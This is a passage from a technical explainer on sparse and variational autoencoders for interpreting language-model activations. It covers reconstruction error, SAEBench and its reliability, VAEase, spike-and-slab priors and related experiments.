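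The same change can also affect FVE and damage to the model differently. He and colleagues trained autoencoders on Qwen3-1.7B with about 16,000 or 65,000 latents and a target L0 of 80 or 160. Averaged over layers, doubling L0 had little effect on FVE but generally reduced the damage to the model's predictions. For the residual stream and MLP outputs, this damage was small in the first two layers, much larger in the next few, and then gradually declined. The larger dictionary was not always better, and had a conspicuously low FVE on attention outputs at layer 2 at both levels of sparsity.

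### What the error contains

The unexplained variance could be noise or contain features that a larger dictionary would learn. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) investigated this by using linear regression to predict the error vector x − x̂ from the original activation.

If an autoencoder does not reconstruct a direction at all, its error along that direction equals the activation's component there, so a linear function of the activation predicts it perfectly. Other errors are harder to predict linearly. For example, if a JumpReLU latent drops weak signals, the error equals the signal when it is below the threshold and is zero when it is above, which no straight line fits well.

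The team could predict between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance in the error vectors of autoencoders from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope. The figure was lower for wider dictionaries and higher L0. Shrinkage was not the main explanation, because it would have made the predicted errors point almost exactly along the activations, and they did not. Large autoencoders also tended to do badly on the same tokens as small ones.

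More worryingly, the part of the error that linear regression could not predict stayed roughly constant in the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B as dictionaries grew, provided that L0 stayed the same. Only the predictable part shrank. If that continues, widening the dictionary will never remove the unpredictable part, which is consistent with the floor in the GPT-4 formula.

Engels and colleagues think that the unpredictable part of the error contains fewer unlearned features than the predictable part. To test this, they trained a new autoencoder on each part. The autoencoder for the predictable part explained 46 per cent of its variance, compared with 41 per cent for the other, and its latents scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability. These gaps are rather small to support the claim that the two parts differ in kind. Improving the encoder did not help much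 either. When the team kept a trained dictionary and searched for better latent values on each input, total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 per cent, but the unpredictable part barely changed.

Both parts of the error damage the language model roughly in proportion to their size. In 2024 Wes Gurnee tested the error as a whole by replacing activations in GPT-2 small with either SAE reconstructions or random points at the same distance from the original activation. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions much more. This suggested that autoencoders were systematically losing information important to those predictions, which MSE could not reveal because it is the same for both replacements.

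Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, argue that random vectors are too weak a baseline. A random vector spreads its length evenly over all directions, including many along which real activations hardly vary, and GPT-2 was less sensitive to such changes. Their baseline instead draws two artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones and moves the original activation along the difference between them. They reproduced Gurnee's result with his baseline, but most of the gap disappeared with theirs. At layer 6, reconstruction errors and the new baseline's changes had nearly the same effect on KL divergence. At some other layers, a difference remained that they could not explain.

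SAE errors do not seem unusually harmful compared with other errors in directions where activations normally vary. But they are much more harmful than evenly spread noise with the same MSE, so using that noise to judge whether an MSE is acceptable leads to overly optimistic conclusions.

### The tests in SAEBench

By 2025 it was common for a paper on a new autoencoder to show a better curve of error against L0 and treat interpretability as secondary. Karvonen and colleagues built SAEBench to give a broader picture. It has eight tests:

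- **Loss recovered** is the score defined above.
- **Automated interpretability** has one language model describe a latent and then use the description to predict which texts activate it.
- **Sparse probing** trains a simple classifier to detect a known concept, such as sentiment, from only the one, two or five most relevant latents.
- **Feature absorption** looks for cases where a general latent, such as one for words starting with S, stays silent because a more specific latent has taken its place.
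- **RAVEL** changes latent values to alter one attribute in the model's predictions, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that others, such as the language spoken there, stay the same.
- **Unlearning** forces biology-related latents to negative values and checks whether the model loses its knowledge of biology but keeps other knowledge.
- **Spurious correlation removal (SCR)** starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse profession with gender, deletes the latents most associated with gender, and measures how much the classifier improves.
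- **Targeted probe perturbation (TPP)** deletes the latents most relevant to one class and checks that the classifier for that class gets worse while the classifiers for other classes do not.

The team ran these tests on more than 200 autoencoders of seven designs, each with 4,000 to 65,000 latents and an L0 between 20 and 1,000. The activations came from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 8 of Pythia-160M.

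Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight tests on Gemma, particularly for L0 between 40 and 200, although Top-K and BatchTopK beat them on loss recovered. Widening the dictionary improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. It also made absorption worse, but only slightly for Matryoshka SAEs. No single L0 was best on every test. Karvonen and colleagues suggest 50 to 150 as a compromise and decline to combine the tests into one number because the weights would be arbitrary.

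On Pythia-160M, the Matryoshka advantage on SCR disappeared. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that the small model represents concepts such as professions too weakly for the tests to work. That is plausible, but with only two models it is hard to rule out that the advantage on Gemma is specific to that model.

### Testing against known features

A test score is useful only if it rises when an autoencoder improves, which is hard to check on a language model because nobody knows the true features behind its activations. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this problem by using artificial activations built from known features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso generated 16,384 feature directions in a 768-dimensional space, with about 34 features active in each activation. Some features are much more common than others, many tend to occur together, and 10,880 are arranged in trees, where a feature can be active only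 if its more general parent is.

The recommended dictionaries have 4,096 directions, deliberately too few, because dictionaries for language models are probably too small as well. The mean correlation coefficient (MCC) pairs each decoder direction with a different true direction and averages how closely the pairs align, with 1 for a perfect match. An F1 score measures whether each latent is active on the right inputs.

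Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true directions best despite having poor FVE. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time, subtracting what each one explains before choosing the next. They reconstructed activations very well without learning the true features, apparently by exploiting accidental overlaps between directions. So a lower reconstruction error can come with a worse dictionary, even in this data, where every feature is a single direction, as sparse autoencoders assume.

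### How reliable are the tests?

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audits six of the SAEBench evaluations, including a newer version of sparse probing that uses 113 datasets instead of five. Chanin first ran each test five times on a single Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. Only the test's random seed changed between runs, so any variation in the scores was noise.

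If s is the standard deviation of those five scores, the scores of two autoencoders tested once each must differ by about 3.93s before one can say with 95 per cent confidence that the autoencoders differ. The table shows this threshold for several tests. The last column gives the rank correlation between each test and MCC in a separate experiment with 35 autoencoders trained on *SynthSAEBench* data, covering five designs and seven values of L0. A correlation of 1 means that the test puts the autoencoders in the same order as MCC, 0 means that the two orders are unrelated, and −1 means that the test reverses the order.

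| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | Correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.035 | +0.70 |
| Sparse probing, 113 datasets, 5 latents | 0.800 | 0.008 | – |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | – |
| RAVEL (disentanglement) | 0.706 | 0.004 | – |
| SCR, 10 latents deleted | 0.174 | 0.031 | +0.65 |
| SCR, 500 latents deleted | 0.351 | 0.086 | −0.64 |
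| TPP, 10 latents deleted | 0.025 | 0.039 | −0.03 |
| TPP, 500 latents deleted | 0.345 | 0.039 | +0.60 |

When ten latents are deleted, TPP's reliable difference is larger than the score itself. When 500 are deleted, TPP's correlation of +0.60 with MCC is not very reassuring either, because the correlation was even stronger when the test used features too rare for the dictionaries to cover.

Chanin also tested four autoencoders, BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs with k = 50 or 100, at 28 checkpoints during training on 1.5 billion tokens. With 500 latents deleted, SCR and TPP scores both fell as training went on. With the usual ten deleted, TPP rose slightly, but SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs.

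Longer training could conceivably make latents worse at separating concepts, so a falling score does not prove that a test is broken. The artificial data provides stronger evidence against SCR. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder for this data, with the true directions as its dictionary and the true feature strengths as its latent values. On SCR with ten latents deleted, 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders scored higher than the perfect one. The correlation between SCR and MCC also changed from +0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied how often or how strongly the artificial features were active, although each correlation is based on only five trained autoencoders. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

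This weakens the SAEBench evidence for Matryoshka SAEs, since SCR and TPP were two of the five tests they led. Matryoshka SAEs still have support from *SynthSAEBench*, where they recovered the known features best.

Sparse probing did better, but with 16 latents it could not distinguish good autoencoders from mediocre ones. It was above 99 per cent accurate on single features for almost every trained autoencoder, although their MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Sparse probing and automated interpretability also do not test the decoder, because they use only the encoder's output. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, so that each latent added the wrong vector to the reconstruction, both scores hardly changed, while the RAVEL score fell from 0.70 to 0.29.

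Researchers usually want to compare autoencoders that differ in one small design choice. Chanin set up such a comparison with four Matryoshka SAEs that differed only in how many nested sizes, from one to four, each training step sampled. Chanin trained each with three seeds on 300 million tokens, then calculated how much of the variation in 34 scores came from the design and how much from the training seed or the checkpoint.

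Only seven scores reliably separated the designs. Four were basic statistics: MSE, FVE, the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions, and the share of latents that were alive. The other three were the 113-dataset version of sparse probing with one latent and with five, and the disentanglement score from RAVEL. On the remaining scores, someone who trained each design once could easily pick a winner that came first only because of its random seed. The four designs may be about equally good, in which case a test should not separate them. The runs were also fairly short.

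Squared error separated autoencoders more cleanly than any of the tests of latents did. Among the four autoencoders trained for 1.5 billion tokens, the differences in MSE between autoencoders were about 14 times as large as its fluctuations between checkpoints. The ratio was between 5 and 7 for the larger version of sparse probing and 1.8 for automated interpretability. But MSE doesn't measure the quality of latents. In the experiment with nested sizes, the four designs had the same MSE ranking with every seed, and the design with the fewest sizes always came first. Nesting is known to make reconstructions somewhat less accurate, so we would expect this ranking whether or not nesting produces better latents.

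## What does a variational autoencoder do differently?

A variational autoencoder (VAE) samples each latent's value, whereas the autoencoders compared so far compute it directly. Diederik Kingma and Max Welling introduced VAEs in 2013 to generate new data, such as images. Researchers later modified the design so that VAEs could find sparse codes.

### Sampling a latent

For each input, the encoder computes two numbers per latent, a mean μᵢ and a variance σᵢ². They define a Gaussian (a bell curve) centred on μᵢ, with a typical width of σᵢ, the standard deviation. The model then proceeds as follows:

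1. Draw a random number εᵢ from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1.
2. Set the latent's value to zᵢ = μᵢ + σᵢεᵢ.
3. Decode the values into a reconstruction x̂, as before.
4. Compute the loss and update the weights.

If the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 0.5 and the random number is −0.6, the latent's value is 1.7.

The formula in the second step is the reparameterisation trick. Training the encoder requires computing how the loss would change if the encoder's outputs changed, and backpropagation can't compute this through a direct random draw. Confining the randomness to εᵢ makes the latent's value an ordinary function of the mean and the standard deviation. Its derivative is 1 with respect to the mean and εᵢ with respect to the standard deviation, so gradients can pass through to the encoder.

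### The loss

A VAE's loss adds a KL term to the reconstruction error:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + β × KL

KL = ½ × the sum over latents of (σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²)

The KL term is the KL divergence between each latent's distribution and the prior, a fixed reference distribution, usually a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. The term is zero for a latent that matches the prior. The latent in the example, with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, has a KL term of about 2.3.

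Noise generally makes reconstruction worse, so without the KL term, training would push every σᵢ towards zero and leave an ordinary autoencoder. The weight β sets how strongly the KL term counteracts this. A large β keeps the latents close to the prior but makes reconstruction worse.

The loss comes from a bound on how probable the model makes its training data. In that derivation, the decoder's output is also the centre of a Gaussian, with variance γ, and the squared error is divided by 2γ. Multiplying every term by 2γ gives the loss above with β = 2γ, so choosing β sets the variance assumed for the decoder's error. The model can also learn γ during training. γ then settles at the average squared error per coordinate, and β doesn't have to be chosen by hand.

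Noise limits how much a latent can tell the decoder about the input. Baker and Li (2025), in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders*, put the maximum at about

½ ln(1 + Var(μ)/σ²) nats,

where Var(μ) is how much the latent's mean varies from token to token. If Var(μ) is 3 and σ² is 1, the limit is 0.69 nats, or one bit, which is enough for a single yes-or-no distinction. Carrying two bits would require σ² to fall to 0.2. A higher β makes both small variances and large means more expensive, so each latent carries less.

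### Why a fixed variance gives no zeros

A VAE's loss does not directly limit the number of active latents. Baker and Li study a variational sparse autoencoder (vSAE) that samples the latents and then keeps only the K farthest from zero (Top-K).

Public implementations of the vSAE fix every variance at 1 by default and, despite the name, skip the sampling, so each latent's value is just its mean. With σᵢ² = 1, the variance terms in the KL formula cancel, leaving

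KL = ½(μ₁² + μ₂² + … + μₘ²),

or half the squared length of the mean vector. Means of (2, 0, 1) cost ½(4 + 0 + 1) = 2.5. This is an L2 penalty, one that grows with the square of each value. Baker and Li point out that the model is then simply a Top-K autoencoder with an L2 penalty added.

An L2 penalty shrinks latent values but does not make them zero. Suppose again that a latent has learned exactly the right direction for an input of strength s. If its value is a, the loss is (s − a)² + ½βa², which is smallest at a = s/(1 + β/2). With β = 0.2, an input of strength 1 gives a value of 0.91, and an input of strength 0.05 gives 0.045. An L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 gives 0.9 and exactly 0 for the same inputs. The L2 penalty's push toward zero weakens as the value shrinks, while L1's stays constant. With an L2 penalty, any zeros therefore have to come from Top-K.

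The L2 penalty may also encourage duplicate latents. If one latent carries a component of size c, the penalty is proportional to c². If two latents with the same decoder direction each carry half of it, the penalty is proportional to 2(c/2)² = c²/2, half as much. An L1 penalty would be the same in both cases.

### How an ordinary VAE switches latents off

A VAE with learned variances can remove a latent without setting it to zero. A latent with mean 0 and variance 1 adds nothing to the KL term, but its value is pure noise, so training shrinks its decoder direction to zero to keep the noise out of the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders, Again?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) call such a latent inactive. An active latent has a very small variance and passes its mean to the decoder almost unchanged.

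The trouble is that a latent has only one decoder direction, which all inputs share. If the decoder is the usual weighted sum of directions, the noise in latent i adds σᵢ²‖dᵢ‖² to the average squared error. Setting the derivative of the whole loss with respect to σᵢ² to zero gives the best variance:

σᵢ² = γ / (γ + ‖dᵢ‖²)

This formula does not depend on the input. With γ = 0.01, a latent whose direction has length one should have a variance of about 0.01 on every input, even those it does not help reconstruct. If its direction has length zero, the variance should always be 1. An ordinary VAE therefore tends towards fixed sparsity, with the same latents active on all inputs, whereas a sparse autoencoder has input-dependent sparsity, with different latents active on different inputs.

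A VAE also penalizes keeping a latent close to zero. A latent with a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.01 adds 1.8 nats to the KL term, whereas a latent at zero in a sparse autoencoder incurs no sparsity penalty.

Lu and colleagues prove that, for a decoder of this kind, the number of active latents in the best solution equals the dimension of the smallest linear space containing the data. For activations of 512 numbers, that is at most 512 active latents, however wide the code is. The same limit ruled out principal component analysis.

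A more complex decoder could partly avoid the problem by keeping a few latents always active and using them to indicate which of the others carry signal. Lu and colleagues object that a decoder powerful enough to do this could also fit a finite training set perfectly with a single latent. Sparse autoencoders are also convenient to interpret because each latent adds one fixed vector to the reconstruction, and a more complex decoder would lose this property.

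### VAEase

VAEase, the design that Lu and colleagues propose, makes a small change to the VAE. Before decoding, it multiplies each sampled latent by one minus its standard deviation:

z̃ᵢ = (1 − σᵢ) zᵢ

Suppose a latent responds to French. On a French text, the encoder might give it a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and the decoder would receive about 0.95 × 2 = 1.9. The encoder can make up the difference with a slightly larger mean. On an English text, the encoder can return the latent to the prior, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The sampled value is then multiplied by zero, so the decoder receives no noise from this latent.

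The noise now adds σᵢ²(1 − σᵢ)²‖dᵢ‖² to the average error, which vanishes when σᵢ is either 0 or 1. The decoder direction can keep its full length while the latent switches on for one input and off for another. (One appendix gives the second factor as 1 − σᵢ², but the definition of z̃ᵢ and a later proof both imply the version here.)

In VAEase, the standard deviations can only scale the sampled values that the decoder receives. If the decoder received the standard deviations as extra inputs instead, the encoder could use them to pass on the whole activation, because they contain no noise. The decoder could then ignore the sampled values, and nothing would favour a sparse code.

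VAEase does not produce exact zeros in practice. A latent with a standard deviation of 0.97 still passes on 3 per cent of its sampled value, so counting active latents requires choosing a cut-off, which is unnecessary with Top-K and JumpReLU.

### What the theorems cover

Lu and colleagues support the design with two main theorems. The first, Theorem 4.5, concerns data that lie on several manifolds, which are smooth curves, surfaces or their higher-dimensional equivalents. It assumes that:

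- the number of latents is at least the sum of the manifolds' dimensions;
- small changes in the input to the encoder's mean function or the decoder cause only proportionately small changes in its output;
- the decoder variance γ approaches zero.

Under these conditions, the best VAEase solution reconstructs the data with error approaching zero. On almost every data point, the number of active latents equals the dimension of the manifold the point lies on.

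An ordinary VAE cannot always achieve this. The proof of Corollary 4.6 uses a VAE with one latent and data consisting of a line and a single, frequently repeated point on it. Ideally, the latent would be active for the line and inactive for the point. But an inactive latent is noise, and a decoder that turns latent values into positions on the line would reconstruct the point at random positions along it.

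Theorem 4.5 gives the right number of active latents but does not determine what they represent. Two active latents on a plane could use any two different directions within it. The theorem also requires many latents if features combine freely. With 100 features, two present at a time, there are 4,950 possible pairs. If each pair spans its own plane, the theorem requires 9,900 latents, although a dictionary of 100 directions could represent all the data. VAEase might still work with fewer, but the theorem does not guarantee it. The theorem also does not guarantee that training finds the best solution.

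The second theorem, Theorem 4.7, is about local minima, which are solutions that no small change can improve, even though better ones may exist elsewhere. It assumes that there are as many latents as coordinates, and that the decoder directions are known in advance and at right angles. The model learns only how far to scale each direction. The encoder can be any function, and the loss covers a single data point. According to the theorem, VAEase then has just one minimum, apart from equivalent solutions with signs flipped.

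Corollary 4.8 covers sparse autoencoders in the same setting. Their loss has a sparsity penalty, such as L1 or L0, and a penalty on the squared decoder scales. Whatever the strengths of the two penalties, the loss has 2ᵈ local minima for some data points, where d is the number of coordinates. With 512 coordinates, that is about 10¹⁵⁴ minima. There are so many because the problem splits into d separate problems, each with one minimum where the latent is off and another where it is on, and every combination of these is a local minimum of the full loss.

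The problem is less serious than it looks from that number. With an L1 penalty, both strengths set to 0.1 and a coordinate of 2, the loss is 4 when the latent is off and about 0.3 at the better minimum. But if the decoder scale adjusts to fit, a latent value of just over 0.001 escapes the bad minimum. The extra minima also depend on letting the scale vary. When decoder directions are kept at length one, as is usual with L1, the loss for each coordinate has a single minimum, at the shrunken value derived earlier.

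The uniqueness claim for VAEase also seems to need another condition, because the proof divides by the latent's mean and so doesn't cover a mean of zero. When the mean and the decoder scale are both zero and the standard deviation is 1, no small change to these three numbers lowers the loss. This point is therefore another local minimum, and it resembles a dead latent.

Neither result covers a realistic dictionary, which has more latents than coordinates, learned directions, and millions or billions of activations to fit at once. Experiments are needed to tell whether VAEase gets stuck less often in practice.

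### Priors with mass at zero

Another way to let latents switch off is to replace the Gaussian prior, which assigns no probability to exact zeros. A spike-and-slab prior makes each latent exactly zero with probability 1 − ρ (the spike) and otherwise draws it from a continuous distribution (the slab). In *Variational Sparse Coding*, Tonolini and colleagues (2019) built a VAE with this prior and found that it separated the underlying factors of the data better than standard VAEs when the number of factors was unknown and objects combined different attributes.

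The encoder now outputs a third number for each latent, ωᵢ, the probability that it is on. Solomon, Leburu and Chung (2026), in *Variational Sparse Paired Autoencoders (vsPAIR) for Inverse Problems and Uncertainty Quantification*, give the resulting KL term for each latent:

½ωᵢ(σᵢ² + μᵢ² − 1 − ln σᵢ²) + ωᵢ ln(ωᵢ/ρ) + (1 − ωᵢ) ln((1 − ωᵢ)/(1 − ρ))

If ρ = 0.01, the penalty is 0.01 nats for a latent that is certainly off and 4.6 nats, plus the usual Gaussian part, for one that is certainly on. The 4.6 nats are the same whatever the active latent's value, so the prior acts much like a penalty on L0, as *Bayesian and L1 Approaches to Sparse Unsupervised Learning* (2011) notes.

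This partly solves the shrinkage problem. Classical sparse coding uses priors that pull latents towards zero even when they are active. *Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding for Unsupervised Feature Discovery* (2012) presents separate control over presence and size as an advantage of the spike-and-slab prior. The formula above does not fully separate the two, because the slab is centred on zero and the μᵢ² term still shrinks active latents.

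A spike-and-slab prior makes the optimisation problem harder. With the standard sparse coding prior, the distribution of latent values that could explain an input has a single peak. *A Truncated EM Approach for Spike-and-Slab Sparse Coding* (2012) explains that it can have several with a spike-and-slab prior. Researchers also have to choose ρ or find a way to learn it, as Solomon and colleagues do.

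Other priors are possible. *Variational Sparse Coding with Learned Thresholding* (2022) lists VAEs with Laplacian and Beta-Bernoulli priors. A Laplacian peaks sharply at zero but, like a Gaussian, assigns zero probability to a value of exactly zero.

### Relaxed gates

The reparameterisation trick for Gaussians does not work for a gate drawn as "on" or "off" at random, because the result jumps between 0 and 1 and so has no useful gradient. A relaxed gate replaces the jump with a steep but smooth curve.

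The hard-concrete gate, which Christos Louizos and colleagues introduced in 2018, can still reach exact zeros. *Softly Symbolifying Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2025) uses it in another kind of network and sets out the steps:

1. Draw u uniformly between 0 and 1.
2. Compute s = sigmoid((ln u − ln(1 − u) + α)/τ), where α controls how likely the gate is to open and the temperature τ controls how abrupt the change is. The sigmoid function turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
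3. Stretch s to a slightly wider range, for example from −0.1 to 1.1.
4. Replace anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1.

With α = 0 and τ = 0.5, a draw of u = 0.02 gives a gate of exactly 0, u = 0.5 gives 0.5, and u = 0.9 gives exactly 1. The probability that the gate is above zero has a simple formula and is about 77 per cent here. Training can penalise the sum of these probabilities, which is the expected number of open gates, without shrinking the values that pass through them. In the Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, each gate has one learned α. An autoencoder for activations would have to compute α from each input for its sparsity to depend on the input.

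Gumbel-Softmax does something similar for a choice among several options. It adds random noise to each option's score and uses a smooth approximation to picking the largest. *Binary Sparse Codes* (Ramos, SaCouto and Wichert, 2026) tests an image autoencoder that divides its latents into groups and activates one per group. Its KL term penalizes departures from an even split in how often each latent is activated, to stop the same few from being chosen every time.

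*Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) applies Gumbel-Softmax to sparse autoencoders whose latents can only be 0 or 1. This improved their reconstructions but could make training unstable when combined with Top-K. Replacing Top-K with GroupMax, which splits the latents into k groups and keeps the largest in each, fixed the instability. However, two latents in the same group can never be active together, even if the model represents both their features at once.

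Baker and Li's vSAE adds noise before Top-K, so chance affects which latents are kept. They suggest relaxed gates and spike-and-slab priors as alternatives.

### VAEs for text and VAEs for activations

Many papers that combine VAEs with language models have a different goal. In *LangVAE and LangSpace*, Carvalho, Zhang and colleagues (2025) place a VAE between two language models. The first model encodes a sentence, the VAE compresses it into 128 latents, and the second model reconstructs the sentence from those latents. The goal is to recover the original words. With BERT as the encoder and GPT-2 as the decoder, the system scored 0.76 on BLEU, which measures the overlap between two texts on a scale from 0 to 1.

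Such latents describe sentences, so even if they separate tense from topic, this would not show that any particular language model represents the two separately. The decoder is also an entire language model, so a latent has no single decoder direction. Latents that are made sparse still describe sentences, as in *Learning Sparse Sentence Encoding without Supervision* (2020), which uses a spike-and-slab prior with a very narrow Gaussian as the spike.

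*UniCog* (2026) falls in between. It aims to find latents behind a model's activations, but treats the probability of the activations as too hard to compute directly, so it uses the probability of the text they produce instead. This is a reason to expect the latents to capture what affects the output, but a low loss would not show that they reconstruct the activations.

### Why use a variational method on activations?

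Baker and Li hoped to control granularity, meaning how general or specific the latents are. Researchers currently influence this through dictionary size. A small dictionary might have one latent for punctuation, while a large one might have separate latents for commas and full stops. In a vSAE, noise should first blur the distinction between nearly identical latents, so raising β might merge them into more general ones. This argument only applies if the model samples, because with the variance fixed and sampling off, no noise is added to the latents.

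Lu and colleagues emphasise that a VAE or VAEase has fewer settings to tune, because it can learn γ and nobody has to search for the right λ or choose k. But researchers often want to set L0 themselves, since comparisons between autoencoders depend on it, and they can't do so directly if the loss has no settings. Some variational designs also don't have fewer settings. A vSAE needs both k and β, and a spike-and-slab prior adds ρ.

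Another attraction of VAEs is that they can estimate uncertainty. Solomon and colleagues work on problems such as reconstructing a medical image from a noisy scan, where it is useful to know which parts of the result are doubtful. With activations, the encoder receives the entire vector, so there is no uncertainty from missing data. It could still be unclear which latents best describe the vector, because a wide dictionary offers many possible combinations. An ordinary VAE with a linear decoder cannot represent that uncertainty for individual inputs, since its optimal variances are the same for every input. In VAEase, the variance does depend on the input, but it also switches the latent on or off, so a high value may only mean that the latent is off.

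Finally, a prior can incorporate existing knowledge. Carvalho and colleagues mention priors with a curved geometry that suits the tree structure of grammar. For activations, a prior could make related latents likely to be active together. Suppose two latents have a correlation of 0.8 under the prior and their variances are fixed at 1. The part of the KL term that depends on their means is then 0.56 for means of (1, 1) and 1.39 for (1, 0), compared with 1 and 0.5 under the standard prior. The correlated prior therefore penalizes activating both latents less than activating just one, which helps if the model uses the two features together. If it doesn't, the latents may show a relationship that comes from the prior rather than the model.

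## Do variational sparse autoencoders reconstruct activations better?

Two papers have tested this on language models, and their results seem to disagree. Lu and colleagues found that VAEase reconstructs activations with less error and fewer active latents than a Top-K autoencoder. Baker and Li found that their vSAE does slightly worse than an ordinary Top-K autoencoder and has far more dead latents. The two designs treat inactive latents differently, which may explain some of the disagreement.

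### VAEase on data of known dimension

Lu and colleagues began with artificial data, where they knew how many latents each input should need. The first dataset had 500,000 points spread over three flat four-dimensional subspaces of a 40-dimensional space. The second had 200,000 points on each of four curved manifolds, which had 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions and lay in a 100-dimensional space.

The experiments compared VAEase with an ordinary VAE and three sparse autoencoders. The first sparse autoencoder used an L1 penalty. The second used a logarithmic penalty, which comes closer than L1 to counting active latents but is harder to optimise. The third used Top-K, with k set to the dimension of the largest manifold.

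VAEase doesn't produce exact zeros, so the team needed a rule for deciding which latents were active. Using test points from one manifold, they averaged each latent's standard deviation for the VAE and VAEase, and its absolute value for the sparse autoencoders. They then chose the cut-off that split the latents into the two most uniform groups. If four latents had standard deviations of 0.04, 0.06, 0.97 and 0.99, the cut-off would fall between 0.06 and 0.97, and the first two latents would count as active.

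| Model | Active latents, flat subspaces | Active latents, curved manifolds |
|---|---|---|
| True dimension | 4, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 10, 10 |
| VAEase | 5, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 11, 11 |
| VAE | 13, 13, 13 | 17, 21, 20, 19 |
| Top-K SAE | 10, 10, 7 | 10, 12, 18, 19 |
| SAE with log penalty | 8, 8, 8 | 15, 28, 39, 31 |
| SAE with L1 | 10, 11, 8 | 20, 26, 39, 29 |

All the models reconstructed the data almost perfectly, so the comparison covers only the number of latents they used. VAEase's count was never off by more than one. The ordinary VAE used 13 latents on every flat subspace, close to the three subspaces' total of 12 dimensions, as the theory predicts for a model that keeps the same latents active on all inputs.

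Top-K can have ten active latents with k = 4, even though no single input can, because Lu and colleagues averaged over a whole manifold before counting. A latent can therefore count as active even if only some of the points use it. They treat this as a failure to find a consistent set of latents for each manifold.

Using more latents than the data has dimensions might not be a failure when the goal is to explain activations. The model from the first section stores French, dogs and court cases as three directions in a plane. If the concepts can occur in pairs, the activations fill this two-dimensional plane. By this measure, two latents would be correct and a third would be an error, even though there are three concepts to find. The experiment supports the claim that VAEase finds the dimension of the data, which is what Theorem 4.5 is about, but finding the features is a different problem.

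### VAEase on language model activations

For the main test on a language model, the team ran text from Pile-10k, a varied collection, through one of the Pythia models and collected 2,098,176 activations of 512 numbers each from an intermediate layer. All five autoencoders had a linear decoder, so each latent had one decoder direction, as usual.

| Model | Reconstruction error | Average active latents |
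|---|---|---|
| SAE with L1 | 46.2 | 38.2 |
| SAE with log penalty | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Top-K SAE | 45.1 | 30.0 |
| VAE | 48.0 | 87.9 |
| VAEase | 39.5 | 22.5 |

VAEase had 12 per cent less error than Top-K with a quarter fewer active latents. It also did better on both measures on embeddings (vectors that summarise whole texts) of 200,000 Yelp reviews, with an error of 0.187 and 16.7 active latents, against 0.217 and 30 for Top-K. The results on images were closer. On FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, Top-K had the lower error (8.11 against 8.39) but used 15 active latents instead of 12.4.

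Lu and colleagues suspect that Top-K did poorly on text because it has to use 30 latents on every input, however simple or complex. That is plausible, but the experiment didn't include BatchTopK or JumpReLU, which were designed to remove this restriction.

An ordinary VAE with a linear decoder tends to use a fixed set of directions, and here it needed about 88 of them to reach an error of 48.0. A fixed set of 22 directions should do worse than a well-chosen set of 88. But VAEase had a much lower error with about 22 active latents on average, so it probably used different latents for different activations, as intended.

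It did much less of this on images. Lu and colleagues counted how many latents were active for one image but not for another. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the average was 0.49 for images of different digits and 0.31 for images of the same digit. About 16 latents were active per image, so almost every image had the same ones active. On FashionMNIST the figures were 2.11 and 0.68. The larger differences between classes suggest that the active latents carry some information about the image's content, but they don't show that any one latent has a clear meaning.

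### How far the VAEase result reaches

The biggest limitation is the small dictionary, which had 300 latents for activations with 512 coordinates, according to the appendix. With 300 directions, a linear decoder can't reach every possible activation even if all its latents are active. The dictionary for the text embeddings was also smaller than its input, with 512 latents for 768 coordinates. Yet in another appendix, Lu and colleagues describe dictionaries for interpreting language models as overcomplete "by design".

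This matters because sparse autoencoders are supposed to handle superposition by using a wide dictionary. With more directions to choose from, a Top-K autoencoder can reconstruct more accurately using the same number of active latents. VAEase might improve as much or more with a wider dictionary, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The counts of active latents also aren't quite comparable. Top-K sets every latent outside the top 30 to exactly zero, but a latent counted as inactive in VAEase can still pass a small value to the decoder. If many did, 22.5 would understate how many latents the reconstruction depends on. This is probably not a large problem. When Lu and colleagues masked latents one after another on FashionMNIST, the error stayed flat until they started to remove informative latents, and then rose sharply. They report similar results on other datasets.

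The baselines may also have been weak. The team trained all five models with a single learning rate for 35 passes over the activations, or about 73 million activations counting repeats. The autoencoders in *Jumping Ahead* each trained on 8 billion activations. The appendix mentions no AuxK loss, resampling or other remedy for dead latents, and losing latents would be harmful in a dictionary of only 300. There is also only one result per model, so it is hard to know how much the numbers would change with another seed.

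An error of 39.5 is also hard to judge, because Lu and colleagues don't convert it to FVE and didn't insert the reconstructions into the language model to measure how much its predictions worsened. They didn't test whether the latents were interpretable either, which they call "well outside the scope of our work". They assume that fewer active latents are easier to explain. That is reasonable if the latents are equally clear, but nobody has checked whether they are.

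### Adding noise and a KL term to Top-K

Baker and Li combined the two methods in the more obvious way, by adding sampling and a KL term to a Top-K autoencoder. They used the residual stream after the first layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The autoencoders had 2,048 latents, with k set to 64, 128, 256 or 512, and were trained for 20,000 steps on TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories. The vSAE needed Top-K because the KL term alone did not make the code sparse.

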